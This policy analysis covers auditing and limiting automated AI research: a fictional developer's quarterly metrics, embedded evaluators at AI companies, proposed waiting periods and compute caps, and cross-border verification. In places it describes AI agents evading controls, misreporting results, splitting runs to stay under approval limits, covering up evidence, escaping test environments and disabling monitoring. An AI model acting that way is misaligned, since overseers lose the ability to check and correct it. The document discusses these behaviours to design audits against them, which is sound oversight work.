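Larkspur, the fictional developer, could send a regulator the confidential report below for the third quarter of 2027. It measures research in the hours staff would have needed without AI, so that the shares can go into the formula. An official should first ask about the new process that runs without human review and the tenfold increase in the size of training run that agents may start alone. Those questions are more urgent than any about the rise in AI's overall share from 24% to 31%, though the official might notice that rise first.

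| Item | April to June | July to September | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research led by AI, total | 24% | 31% | Hours needed without AI; people rated 400 sampled tasks |
| Choosing experiments | 10% | 10% | 10% of all hours |
| Writing code | 40% | 50% | 40% of all hours |
| Running experiments | 25% | 35% | 20% of all hours |
| Analysing results | 10% | 15% | 20% of all hours |
| Deciding what goes into the next model | 0% | 0% | 10% of all hours |
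| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours completed without help | 29% | 34% | 600 attempts each quarter, including failures |
| Research computing power used by AI agents | 13% | 18% | Job logs for the whole quarter |
| Research spending on staff, on training and experiments, and on running agents | 24%, 66%, 10% | 21%, 65%, 14% | Company accounts |
| Largest training run that an agent may start without approval | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Full list of permissions attached |
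| Processes that change a model before a person reads the results | None | One: choosing the mix of training data | Description attached |
| Serious defects found after approval | 4 of 500 | 9 of 500 | Random sample of changes written by AI |
| Changes that the responsible employee could explain | 46 of 50 | 41 of 50 | Interviews about a random sample |
| Attempts by AI systems to get around controls | 2 | 3, one of them serious | Monitoring logs; incident reports attached |
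| Time for the compute needed to reach a fixed score to halve | 4.5 months | 3.8 months | Same tests each quarter, including unreleased models |
| Changes in method since the last report | None | None | Signed by the head of research |

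## Placing auditors and evaluators inside the companies

Larkspur compiled every figure in its quarterly report, including those about its own failures. An official who doubts that only 9 of 500 changes had serious defects can ask to see the 500, but Larkspur chose those too. To check the report properly, an outsider needs access to the original records.

In a periodic audit, an outside firm visits for a few weeks, usually once a year. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer, with access close to an employee's, and has more freedom to investigate anything that looks odd. A government inspector on site can do similar work, but has legal powers and can't be dismissed by the company.

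| | Periodic audit | Embedded evaluator | Government inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Usually the company | The company, by agreement | The agency |
| Who pays | Usually the company | The company or the evaluator's donors | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees |
| What they can see | Code, logs, training records and staff, as far as the standard requires | Much of what safety staff see, with agreed exceptions | Whatever the statute allows |
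| What they can publish | What the law or the contract allows | Their own findings, often after redaction | What the agency's rules allow |
| Who gets the findings | The company's board, sometimes a regulator | The company and usually the public | The agency, which may be able to act on them |

No US or EU law yet puts a resident inspector in an AI company. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, but only for a particular evaluation. In the US, nuclear plants and the largest banks have resident officials, and both industries pay much of the cost through fees. The nuclear regulator publishes most of its inspection reports, while bank examiners' reports are confidential, so resident inspection doesn't guarantee that the public learns what inspectors find.

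### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control to which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia committed in the accord of 29 September 2026. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" also checks the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

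Because the accord mentions training, it covers a stage that most laws don't. But it doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor and method.

CNA (2026) reported that the White House met the companies on 3 December and announced deadlines. By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The announcement set no penalty for missing a deadline. The auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards exist, and until then they could check each company only against its own policies.

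National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the accord within the Super Intelligence Force, according to Stan. The force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability" and would be an obvious place to say what auditors should check.

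The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says that this could raise antitrust concerns and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The antitrust risk would be smaller if the government wrote the standards.

### Audits under state law

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor may have to read sensitive material on the developer's premises. The audit report goes to the state's emergency management agency, and the public gets a version too. Because the audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass more easily.

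California has started by regulating auditors before requiring audits. Random Lengths News reports that Governor Newsom has told state agencies to fast-track two new laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Developers would have to use such verifiers only if the legislature adopted Newsom's November recommendations, which call for independent testing against state standards during training, development and deployment.

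### Anthropic's evaluators

Dario Amodei promised in September to embed evaluators with employee-level access at Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons.

The six team members have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

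Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need its approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude took place under a confidentiality agreement and shouldn't count as an audit. By October 2025, METR was reviewing an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. In early 2026, four companies, including Google and Meta, gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

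Five days after the October announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old terms. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. That is reassuring about this one review, but a reviewer who knows that the company holds a veto may write more cautiously from the start, which wouldn't appear in a count of redactions.

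### OpenAI's evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, whose terms Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey.
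- Transluce has six weeks to check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and can't publish results about models used only internally.
- Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

These are useful projects, but they fall short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the central task of an audit. The assessors don't have access to Slack, where much of the company's informal discussion happens. They can have substantive conversations only with staff on a list OpenAI has approved, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which relies partly on NPR's reporting. Apollo can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or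 Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, says OpenAI treats auditors in the programme as contractors hired for specific tasks. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI also counts the programme towards its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

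Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that too little model access, information or time can each make an evaluation less rigorous. OpenAI's assessors may see unreleased models and training data that few outsiders have seen, but still lack the time or conversations they need to understand them. The EU's code of practice won't settle how much access is enough, because it calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

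### Auditing research done by agents

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make sure that the results of a model test are informative about other settings. An auditor of automated AI research can avoid part of this problem by examining what agents did in the company's real work and who allowed it. The auditor can check the indicators in Larkspur's report, but most of the evidence is in logs, approvals and data centre records.

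Suppose that Larkspur's agents completed 30,000 runs in a quarter and that 1% of them were faulty, for example because the agent misreported a result. If an auditor draws n runs at random, the chance of missing every faulty one is about 0.99^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The auditor therefore needs to read a sample of 299 runs, or about 300. The sample size hardly depends on the total number of runs, so it would be about the same for 3 million. At 20 minutes per run, reading 300 takes 100 hours.

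Finding one fault is much easier than measuring how common faults are. If the auditor finds 3 faulty runs in a sample of 300, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.3% to 2.9%, or roughly 100 to 870 faulty runs overall. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor misses 30% of them, the sample has to grow from 300 to about 425.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare sabotage. If one run in a thousand is faulty, auditors must read about 2,850 of 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty run, which would take six people about four weeks. If only one of the 30,000 is faulty, they must read 28,500 for the same chance. Auditors should therefore also read every run in which an agent changed its own permissions, edited monitoring code or altered the program that scores new models.

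An auditor's sample is unreliable if the list it comes from is incomplete or inaccurate. In October METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as critical security infrastructure. An auditor can compare the agents' logs with records that the agents can't edit, such as the data centre's list of jobs.

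That list is also the best place to start when tracing approvals, because Larkspur's folder of approved experiments leaves out any that ran without approval. Larkspur lets agents start training runs of up to 10^22 FLOP on their own, so the auditor should pick larger runs from the job list and ask who approved each one and what that person had read. An approval given ten seconds after a forty-page proposal arrived is weak evidence of review. The auditor should also look for groups of runs just under the limit, since an agent could split one large experiment into several small ones.

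The last check is whether the reported projects account for the company's computing power. Larkspur's 50,000 chips provide 110.4 million chip-hours over the 92 days from July to September. Suppose the projects it reports add up to 101 million. The other 9.4 million, or 8.5%, may be idle time and broken chips. But at the speed assumed earlier, they would also be enough for a training run of about 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, so an auditor who accepts "about 90% accounted for" could miss a frontier model.

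### Payment, staff and secrets

Companies currently choose their own evaluators, so the worry about losing next year's contract applies here too. The two sides can also become close. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire is said to have turned the idea down. METR is in a stronger position because it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. It could keep operating if it lost access to one company, but it would have much less to publish.

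Listed companies also pay their financial auditors, so payment alone needn't disqualify an auditor. But since 2002 American law has made a committee of each company's independent directors responsible for hiring its auditor, and a separate oversight board inspects the audit firms. The accord's board committees could take responsibility for hiring AI auditors, and California's registry might develop into something like the oversight board. Under a stricter arrangement, all developers would pay into a fund, and a regulator would use it to hire auditors and assign them to companies.

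Expertise is harder to buy. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Still, one METR employee found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring in three weeks this spring, and a two-person team from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI in the autumn. Neither exercise could show how many vulnerabilities remained. Some of the work doesn't need AI researchers, since an ordinary auditor with data centre experience could reconcile chip-hours.

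The companies' fear for their trade secrets makes the shortage of evaluators worse. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear has some basis, since evaluators can take ideas to competitors, and attackers stole an access key from METR this year, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

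Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR's embedded team can't share Anthropic's secrets even with METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. That separation is a better safeguard than withholding the architecture, because the architecture may be part of the risk. If a new design let a model reason without writing its steps down, the model would be harder to monitor, and an evaluator would need to know about the design. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it, but the company itself decides whether they do.

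### Publication and the role of government

Reuters reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text. When outside researchers reported on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the Reuters article. The researchers said the main findings remained intact. More than 200 researchers have since signed an open letter calling for independent reviews, broad access and protection from retaliation.

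Evaluators can accept redactions of technical details and still publish a clear conclusion, but readers can't check that conclusion if the evidence for it is redacted. If METR reports that it considers a risk low but can't explain why, readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is some improvement, since METR has less to gain from the answer, but an official with the right to read the unredacted report could check the reasoning.

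A government inspector would also have advantages over a private evaluator. The company couldn't dismiss the inspector or decide which employees to make available, and serious findings would go directly to an agency that might have the power to act. However, CAISI can hardly afford enough testers now, and the Fable 5 directive gave companies reason to fear that an inspector's notes would reach a hostile White House.

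The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, the Associated Press reported. The congressional bills differ on whether private verifiers or government staff should test models. Both could check research inside companies. Licensed private auditors could do most of the reading, and a small government team could receive their full reports and repeat part of the sampling without telling the company in advance which runs it would choose.

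## Setting limits on automated AI research

Auditors can find out how much of Larkspur's research its agents do, but no American law in force limits that share. Six proposals would set a limit, though none was law as of 4 December 2026. The mildest would require a document before a training run, and the most severe would permanently ban AI that surpasses people.

| Proposal | Trigger | What it forbids | Who decides | Start | How a breach would show |
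|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case (OpenAI) | A planned training run | Starting without a written case | The developer, unless a law names an agency | When a developer adopts it | Chip records show a run with no case on file |
| Waiting period (Amodei) | A new model that advances the frontier | Using it to improve future models for 60 to 90 days | Congress; an agency could extend the wait | After a law passes; Anthropic is trying 14 days | Logs show which model each agent ran |
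| SAFE AI Act draft | A requirement from CAISI | Growth beyond a bound, or too little human oversight | CAISI | 18 months after enactment | Government evaluators in the company see it |
| Cap on computing power (California) | A state finding that the risk is unacceptable | Giving AI-run research more than a set share | The state | January 2028 by default | Quarterly reports and licensed evaluators |
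| Ban until safeguards exist (Khanna) | A model that improves itself or changes its own controls | That activity, without approval | A new federal agency | After a law passes | Auditors in every lab report it |
| Permanent ban (Sanders and Casar) | AI that surpasses human intellect | Building it at all | Congress | After a law passes | Inspectors would have to watch training runs |

### From a safety case to a ban

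A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe. British nuclear and offshore oil operators have written them for decades, and in September 2026 OpenAI suggested writing one before a training run. Larkspur's might argue that the new model can't reach the internet during training, that no agent can edit the program that scores its answers without an engineer noticing, and that staff will stop the run if the model exceeds a specified score. Writing this down makes people think about the run before it starts. But if Larkspur also approves the document, it can start the run without convincing anyone outside the company.

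Dario Amodei of Anthropic would make a similar document compulsory. His essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), lists five principles for legislation, beginning with a risk assessment before a company trains a frontier model or uses it internally. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile commentary, agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei also asks for embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a power to stop models that pass set capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

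The speed limit is the waiting period in the table. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor, because it would give people time to study a new model before that model helps build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days from the end of training, not from release, and exempts safety work. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's pledge in full.

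The SAFE AI Act draft, as quoted by Hashim and colleagues, would let CAISI require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". CAISI could also require them to maintain set levels of "meaningful human oversight". Under that wording, a company might choose its own bound and CAISI would only enforce it, so the final text should state who chooses the bound.

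A limit on inputs is easier to check than a limit on capabilities. If CAISI let each training run use at most twice the computation of the last, Larkspur's next run could use up to 2.16 × 10^26 FLOP, and CAISI could use chip records to check that it did not exceed this. But if better methods had meanwhile halved the computation needed for a given result, the new run could achieve what would have taken four times the last run's computation with the old methods. A limit on capabilities would cover this gain, but it could be checked only after the model existed.

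The sponsors promise civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The 18-month delay is a bigger weakness. Wiblin cites evidence that AI systems might do essentially all the work of building their successors as soon as next summer. If this early estimate is right, SAFE's oversight rules would come more than a year late even if the president signed the bill in March.

California could act sooner. The recommendations of 18 November include a power to cap the "development and use of recursive self-improvement", in the words of Random Lengths News. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The law itself would not cap that share, but the state could if it judged the risk unacceptable. If a company exceeded a cap on the first day of a quarter, the state might not find out for three months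 unless an evaluator was monitoring the job logs.

The state legislature returns on 7 December. An ordinary bill passed next year would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect on the day the governor signs it, but it needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold that many seats, though some may oppose the strictest rules. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. When Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the plan, he mentioned its standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but not the cap.

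Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity, according to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026). Staff who disabled logging or a kill switch would face criminal penalties. The ban's scope depends on how self-improvement is defined. It would stop work that Anthropic and OpenAI do every day if the definition includes agents that write training code for an engineer to approve, but would affect no current work if the definition covers only a loop with no people in it.

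Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. At first, the pause would restrict developers more than the ban would. Models already beat people at some intellectual tasks and fail at others, so regulators would need a test for whether a model surpasses human capabilities before they could enforce the ban. Testing finished models would be too late, because the company would already have built what the law forbids, so regulators would have to stop training runs based on forecasts of what they might produce.

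### A waiting period against Anthropic's releases

Anthropic released four frontier models between June and September 2026, at intervals of 45, 39 and 21 days. The table shows when each model could have started work on its successors if the waiting period had begun at release.

| Model | Released | After 14 days | After 60 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 23 June | 8 August | 7 September |
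| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 7 August | 22 September | 22 October |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 15 September | 31 October | 30 November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 6 October | 21 November | 21 December |

All three gaps are shorter than 60 days. With a 60-day wait, Fable 5 would have become available for research on 8 August, 15 days after Opus 5 came out, and Opus 5 would have become available on the day Opus 5.5 replaced it. With a 90-day wait, Fable 5 and Opus 5 would each have been two releases behind when they became available. The 14-day wait would have ended before the next release each time, leaving 31, 25 and 7 days to use the newest model.

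Release dates are a poor substitute for the dates when training ended, though. Companies finish training a model well before they release it, and they don't usually say when. If Anthropic had finished each model 40 days before release, a 60-day wait from the end of training would have ended 20 days after release, and a 14-day wait would have ended 26 days before it. The time between releases may also differ from the time between the ends of training, since two releases can share one base model.

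As a simplified example of how a wait could affect self-improvement, suppose that each model needs 45 days of research work to produce a better one, and that only the newest model does research.

| Wait | Length of one generation | Generations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 days | 8.1 |
| 14 days | 59 days | 6.2 |
| 60 days | 105 days | 3.5 |
| 90 days | 135 days | 2.7 |

A wait of 60 to 90 days would cut the number of generations by more than half. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. Häggström, who thinks the 14-day offer is almost worthless, supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540, long enough for a legislature to act.

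A statute would also have to define when training ends, because developers adjust a model until shortly before release. If every adjustment restarted the two-month period, a company couldn't fix a small fault without waiting another two months. If no adjustment restarted it, a company could declare training finished early, wait out the period and then train the model further. A sensible rule might restart the period only when the extra training uses more than a set share of the computation used in the original training.

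### A 5% cap on Larkspur's chips

California's recommendations, as their supporters describe them, give the state a power to set a cap and leave the number for later. Suppose it chose 5% of a company's computing power. Larkspur has 50,000 chips, so the cap would be 2,500. In an average week of the quarter it uses them like this:

| Use | Chips |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 20,000 |
| Training the next model, with agents choosing the mix of data | 14,000 |
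| Experiments that people designed and agents coded | 6,500 |
| Experiments that agents designed and launched | 3,000 |
| Running the agents that do capability research | 1,000 |
| Running the agents that do safety research | 500 |
| Running the agents that do ordinary software work | 1,500 |
| Idle or broken | 3,500 |

If AI research means only running the capability agents, Larkspur uses 2% of its chips for it and could more than double that under the cap. Adding the experiments these agents launch brings the share to 8%, and Larkspur would have to free 1,500 chips to comply. Adding safety research brings it to 9%. If experiments that people designed also count because agents wrote the code, the share is 22%. If the main training run counts too, because agents chose its data, the share is 50% and the cap would shut down most of the company's development.

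The experiments that agents launch clearly belong in the count, because otherwise a company could comply while its agents used most of its chips. The main training run probably doesn't belong, since a rule that counts a whole run because of one automated decision would forbid nearly everything. The 6,500 chips in the middle row are the hardest to classify, and a company could move experiments into that row by having an employee sign each proposal.

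The share also depends on which chips are counted. Larkspur's capability agents and their experiments take 8% of all 50,000 chips, but 16% of the 25,000 used for research and training. A cap based on all chips rises when the company buys more. If Larkspur doubled its fleet to serve new customers, its agents could use 5,000 chips under the same rule. More efficient agents would weaken the cap too. If the computing power needed to run an equally good agent halved every six months, the same chips could run four times as many agents after a year. The state would have to review the cap often or set it in absolute terms.

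### Telling AI research from other software work

Wiblin, who supports the cap, warns that the law must define AI research so that companies can't avoid the cap by relabeling their work. This is difficult because the same change can improve a product and speed up AI development. For example, an agent at Larkspur rewrites a program that loads data onto chips, and the chips spend less time waiting. Customers get faster answers, and the next training run finishes a week sooner. The engineer who asked for the change may not have had either purpose in mind, and a company that knows the rule will record the change as a customer improvement.

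Some safety research also makes models more useful, such as methods that make them follow instructions more reliably. Anthropic's exemption for safety research is still reasonable, because a waiting period would waste the time it gained if people couldn't use the best model to look for faults. But someone outside the company should check which work qualifies for the exemption.

A rule based on which files the work changes would be easier to enforce than one based on the work's purpose. The code that trains a model, the data it learns from and the program that scores its answers are identifiable files, and companies keep records of who changed them. A law could require a person to understand and approve every change to these files. The data-loading program might fall outside such a rule, but that would be acceptable. This is a reason to prefer the human oversight power in SAFE to a cap on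 computing power, at least until someone finds a better definition. Auditors would still need to question a sample of approvers to check that they understood the changes.

### Rivals at home and abroad

President Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China might catch up, according to Infocom, a Greek technology site. That risk is the best reason to have no limit at all. Amodei himself puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. If a 90-day wait delayed an American company by the full 90 days, it would use up a quarter to a half of that lead, and the next model would face another wait.

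The actual loss of progress would be smaller, because research would continue during the wait. But the safety benefit would shrink for the same reason. Someone who thinks older models can keep research moving at almost full speed should expect the wait to add little risk of losing to China and little safety.

Amodei answers Trump by proposing to hold China back by other means. He wants Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and add three related bills, the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. In a separate commentary, Wiblin says it seems entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing American model weights, which would complicate both men's arguments. Faster American research would then also speed up Chinese research, and spending a few weeks on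 security would protect the lead better than spending them on a new model.

Competition among American developers is a stronger objection to voluntary limits. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", Freedom Bunker reports. A company that slows down alone loses customers and may change nothing else. A law that applied to every American developer would remove that problem, which is Amodei's main reason for wanting one.

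A limit could also move research to places without oversight. Anthropic's pledge covers only what Anthropic does with its own models. A competitor could buy access to a new Claude model on the day of its release and immediately use it for AI research. Under a legal waiting period, the developer would have to forbid this in its terms of service and then identify which of its thousands of customers were writing training code. A company might also hand experiments to a contractor below the law's threshold, or rent chips abroad. Wiblin doubts that companies could move all their researchers out of California within months, and he is probably right, but computing workloads are much easier to move, and checking them in another country is a separate problem.

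### What the extra time would buy

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down so that risk prevention has time to keep up, and said that progress "will still seem fast". Wiblin adds that companies need time while models are around human level, so that staff can test a model's character and check its work before it becomes good enough to hide its faults.

The only recent evidence comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters report on Amodei's essay published in The Straits Times, repeats his claim that the six-week delay helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues. That is more than 400 a day, so most were presumably small or found by automated tools, though Amodei gives no breakdown by severity. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100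 others are due to follow. These moves may matter more than the delay itself, because a company that pauses a model but keeps everyone on capability research learns little about safety.

Critics of the waiting period mostly think it is too short. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that "nothing he proposes would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project have a more fundamental objection, which is that scientists don't know how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become, so a regulator who approves models one by one may end up approving dangerous work. If they are right, 90 days of unreliable testing would produce false confidence, and a longer period would not fix that.

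That argument doesn't fully support their conclusion. Many of the faults that caused trouble in 2026 were ordinary ones that engineers know how to look for, such as test environments that agents could escape and monitoring that agents could disable. Extra weeks help engineers find such faults. They help much less in determining whether a model secretly has other goals, which first requires better methods. Making the company wait until it passes a stated test would suit both cases better than a fixed number of days, but someone would have to design the test.

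### Who wants which limit

The Trump administration opposes binding rules on the pace of AI. Besides competition with China, it can point to the harm that delay could cause. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a slowdown would mean that some patients die who could otherwise have been cured.

The companies are divided, and their positions are hard to determine. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country joined.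 The question is fair because Amodei could then no longer cite authoritarian states, and would have to base his case against a pause on AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely.

Anthropic's lobbying also weakens its case. Its June framework, as summarised by The Decoder, included a rating and assignment system to stop companies from picking lenient evaluators. In October it circulated a bill under which developers could pay their own evaluators and the government could block a model only in narrow circumstances. A spokesperson said the bill represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill's powers and its treatment of state law both differ from those in Amodei's November essay, which says states should be free to go further in most areas. Charlie Bullock of LawAI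 suggests writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

Some critics see the whole campaign as self-interest. Hot Air argues that outside evaluators would come from a network with close ties to Anthropic, and the founder Brivael Le Pogam says that rules written for companies with large legal teams would keep newcomers out. Le Pogam's argument is a good one against costly licences and compulsory insurance, which Khanna's bill includes, but a poor one against the waiting period. The waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a start-up that was catching up could use its new model at once while the leaders waited.

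Supporters of a full ban argue from the fact that nobody knows where the danger lies. Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down still leaves the car heading for an edge that nobody can see. A ban is also simpler than a cap or a waiting period, with fewer definitions for companies to exploit. But it requires the most from other countries, since one large developer abroad could make giving up the research pointless.

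Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, calls whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the debate over pacing. People who doubt that automated AI research will run out of control can cite the outside tests by Kirgis and colleagues and by Epoch AI, in which the agents' work fell short of professional standards. If choosing good questions stays hard for machines, the research will keep needing people and may never run out of control, and a cap would slow useful work without any benefit. This evidence supports waiting before a ban, but it isn't a reason to reject quarterly reports or a cap that the state can leave unused, because both would impose little burden if the danger never comes.

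The obstacle in Congress is the president's veto. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for a limit, supporters would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

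## Checking limits on AI development across borders

A limit that covers only American companies doesn't restrain developers abroad, and a government that can't check on its rivals has little reason to hold back its own companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to work on this problem. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total soon passed 1,200.

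The signers ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They say these tools don't exist today, and that companies and countries are each under pressure not to slow down alone. The signers include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several senior people at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic also issued statements of support. Meta declined to comment and Google had not yet replied, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

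The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a pause. The letter also doesn't specify how much development should slow, what would trigger a slowdown, which work it would cover or what the tools would be. Fortune (2026) called the language "notably careful and slightly vague". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers this a strength, because people who think it is too early to slow down can still support getting ready. The signatures are therefore good evidence that the signers support building the tools, but weak evidence that they support any particular limit, such as a waiting period or a cap.

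### What inspectors have to find

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed survey of possible tools. It divides inspection into four tasks: confirming that the computing work a developer declared took place as described, that this work followed the rules, that the known data centres did no other work, and that there are no large hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so their overall chance of catching it is roughly their chance on that task.

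The size of site they need to find depends on the limit. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and that each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and reaches 40% of it. With 100,000 chips, a run of that size takes

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

With 5,000 chips it takes 20 times as long, or about 580 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The chips in this example are about as fast as an H100, so each needs about a kilowatt.

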